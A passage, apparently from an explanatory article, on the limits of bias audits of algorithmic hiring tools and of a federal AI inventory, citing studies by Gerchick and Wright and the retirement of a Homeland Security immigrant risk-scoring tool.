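Repeated audits of the same tool could show whether gaps between groups shrink over time. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. Some of the new reports appeared to use data from the same period as the old ones, and few gave a version number. A better ratio could therefore come from a fairer tool, a different set of applicants or a different choice of data. Employers and auditors often put the new report at the old web address, so anyone who had not saved the old report lost access to its figures.

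Wright and colleagues concluded that researchers can't tell whether the law has reduced discrimination in hiring, increased it or made it harder to monitor. The federal inventory has the same limitation, even for tools that agencies have withdrawn. In its July 2026 update, Homeland Security retired "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated immigrants from one to five on how likely they were to evade the authorities. Wirtschafter guessed that the tool had not helped in the way the agency intended. The department did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment, and outsiders can't tell from the entry whether the scores were accurate or harsher on some nationalities than others, or whether anyone had checked.
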